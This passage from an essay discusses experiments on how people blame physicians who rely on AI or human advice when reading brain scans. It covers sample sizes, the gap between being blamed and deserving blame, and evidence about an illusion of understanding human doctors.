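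Large numbers of both emergency physicians and members of the public should take part. With about 140 people in each group, as in the double-reading experiment, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 17 percentage points, say between 50% and 67%. To have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference, they would need nearly 1,600 people in each group. A small study that found no difference would therefore not settle whether one exists.

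### From blaming to deserving blame

Even a perfect version of this experiment would only show whom people blame. A hospital can still use the results to predict how a jury will react, and a physician can use them to guess what her colleagues will say. The results can also reveal bad incentives, such as the one that worries Baird.

But whether she deserves the blame is a different question, and the experiments give reasons not to answer it by majority opinion. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, the jurors split evenly on identical facts, so if there is a right answer, half of them got it wrong. Most of the vignettes also end in disaster. The physician makes the same decision with the same information whether or not her patient turns out to have a bleed, so if people blame her only when he does, they are responding to her luck. Some philosophers think luck can affect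 what people deserve, but they need an argument for that beyond survey results.

Findings about why people blame can be more useful, because they can show that an intuition has a poor source. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, argued that people resist medical AI partly because they overestimate how well they understand human doctors. They asked participants to rate their understanding of how a doctor or an algorithm decides whether a mark on the skin might be cancer, explain the process, and then rate their understanding again. Participants had understood neither very well, but only the doctor had seemed familiar, and having to explain the process reduced their confidence more for the doctor than for the algorithm.

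Suppose a member of the inquiry feels that the physician was foolish to rely on an AI she couldn't understand, but wouldn't have felt this if she had relied on the neuroradiologist. If the feeling comes from the member's illusion of understanding how neuroradiologists read scans, it is poor evidence that relying on the AI was worse. This doesn't show that the two kinds of reliance are equally good, since the inquiry might have other grounds for treating them differently, such as a missing validation study. Cadario and colleagues' experiments don't address those grounds.

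Findings of equal treatment need the same scrutiny. In Leib and colleagues' study, evaluators could punish only the decision-maker, which may have led them to ignore the adviser. Physicians follow AI and human advice about equally often, but that doesn't make either habit right, because a whole profession can be careless in the same way.

What physicians do in practice still affects how much anyone can fairly expect of one of them. Radiologists in the first X-ray experiment accepted about half of the wrong suggestions they saw, so an inquiry shouldn't take a faint white line on the image as enough reason to assume that a careful physician would have resisted a wrong "no bleed". If reading the scan before hearing the verdict would have helped her resist it, the inquiry should ask whether her hospital gave her the time and training to read the scan first.
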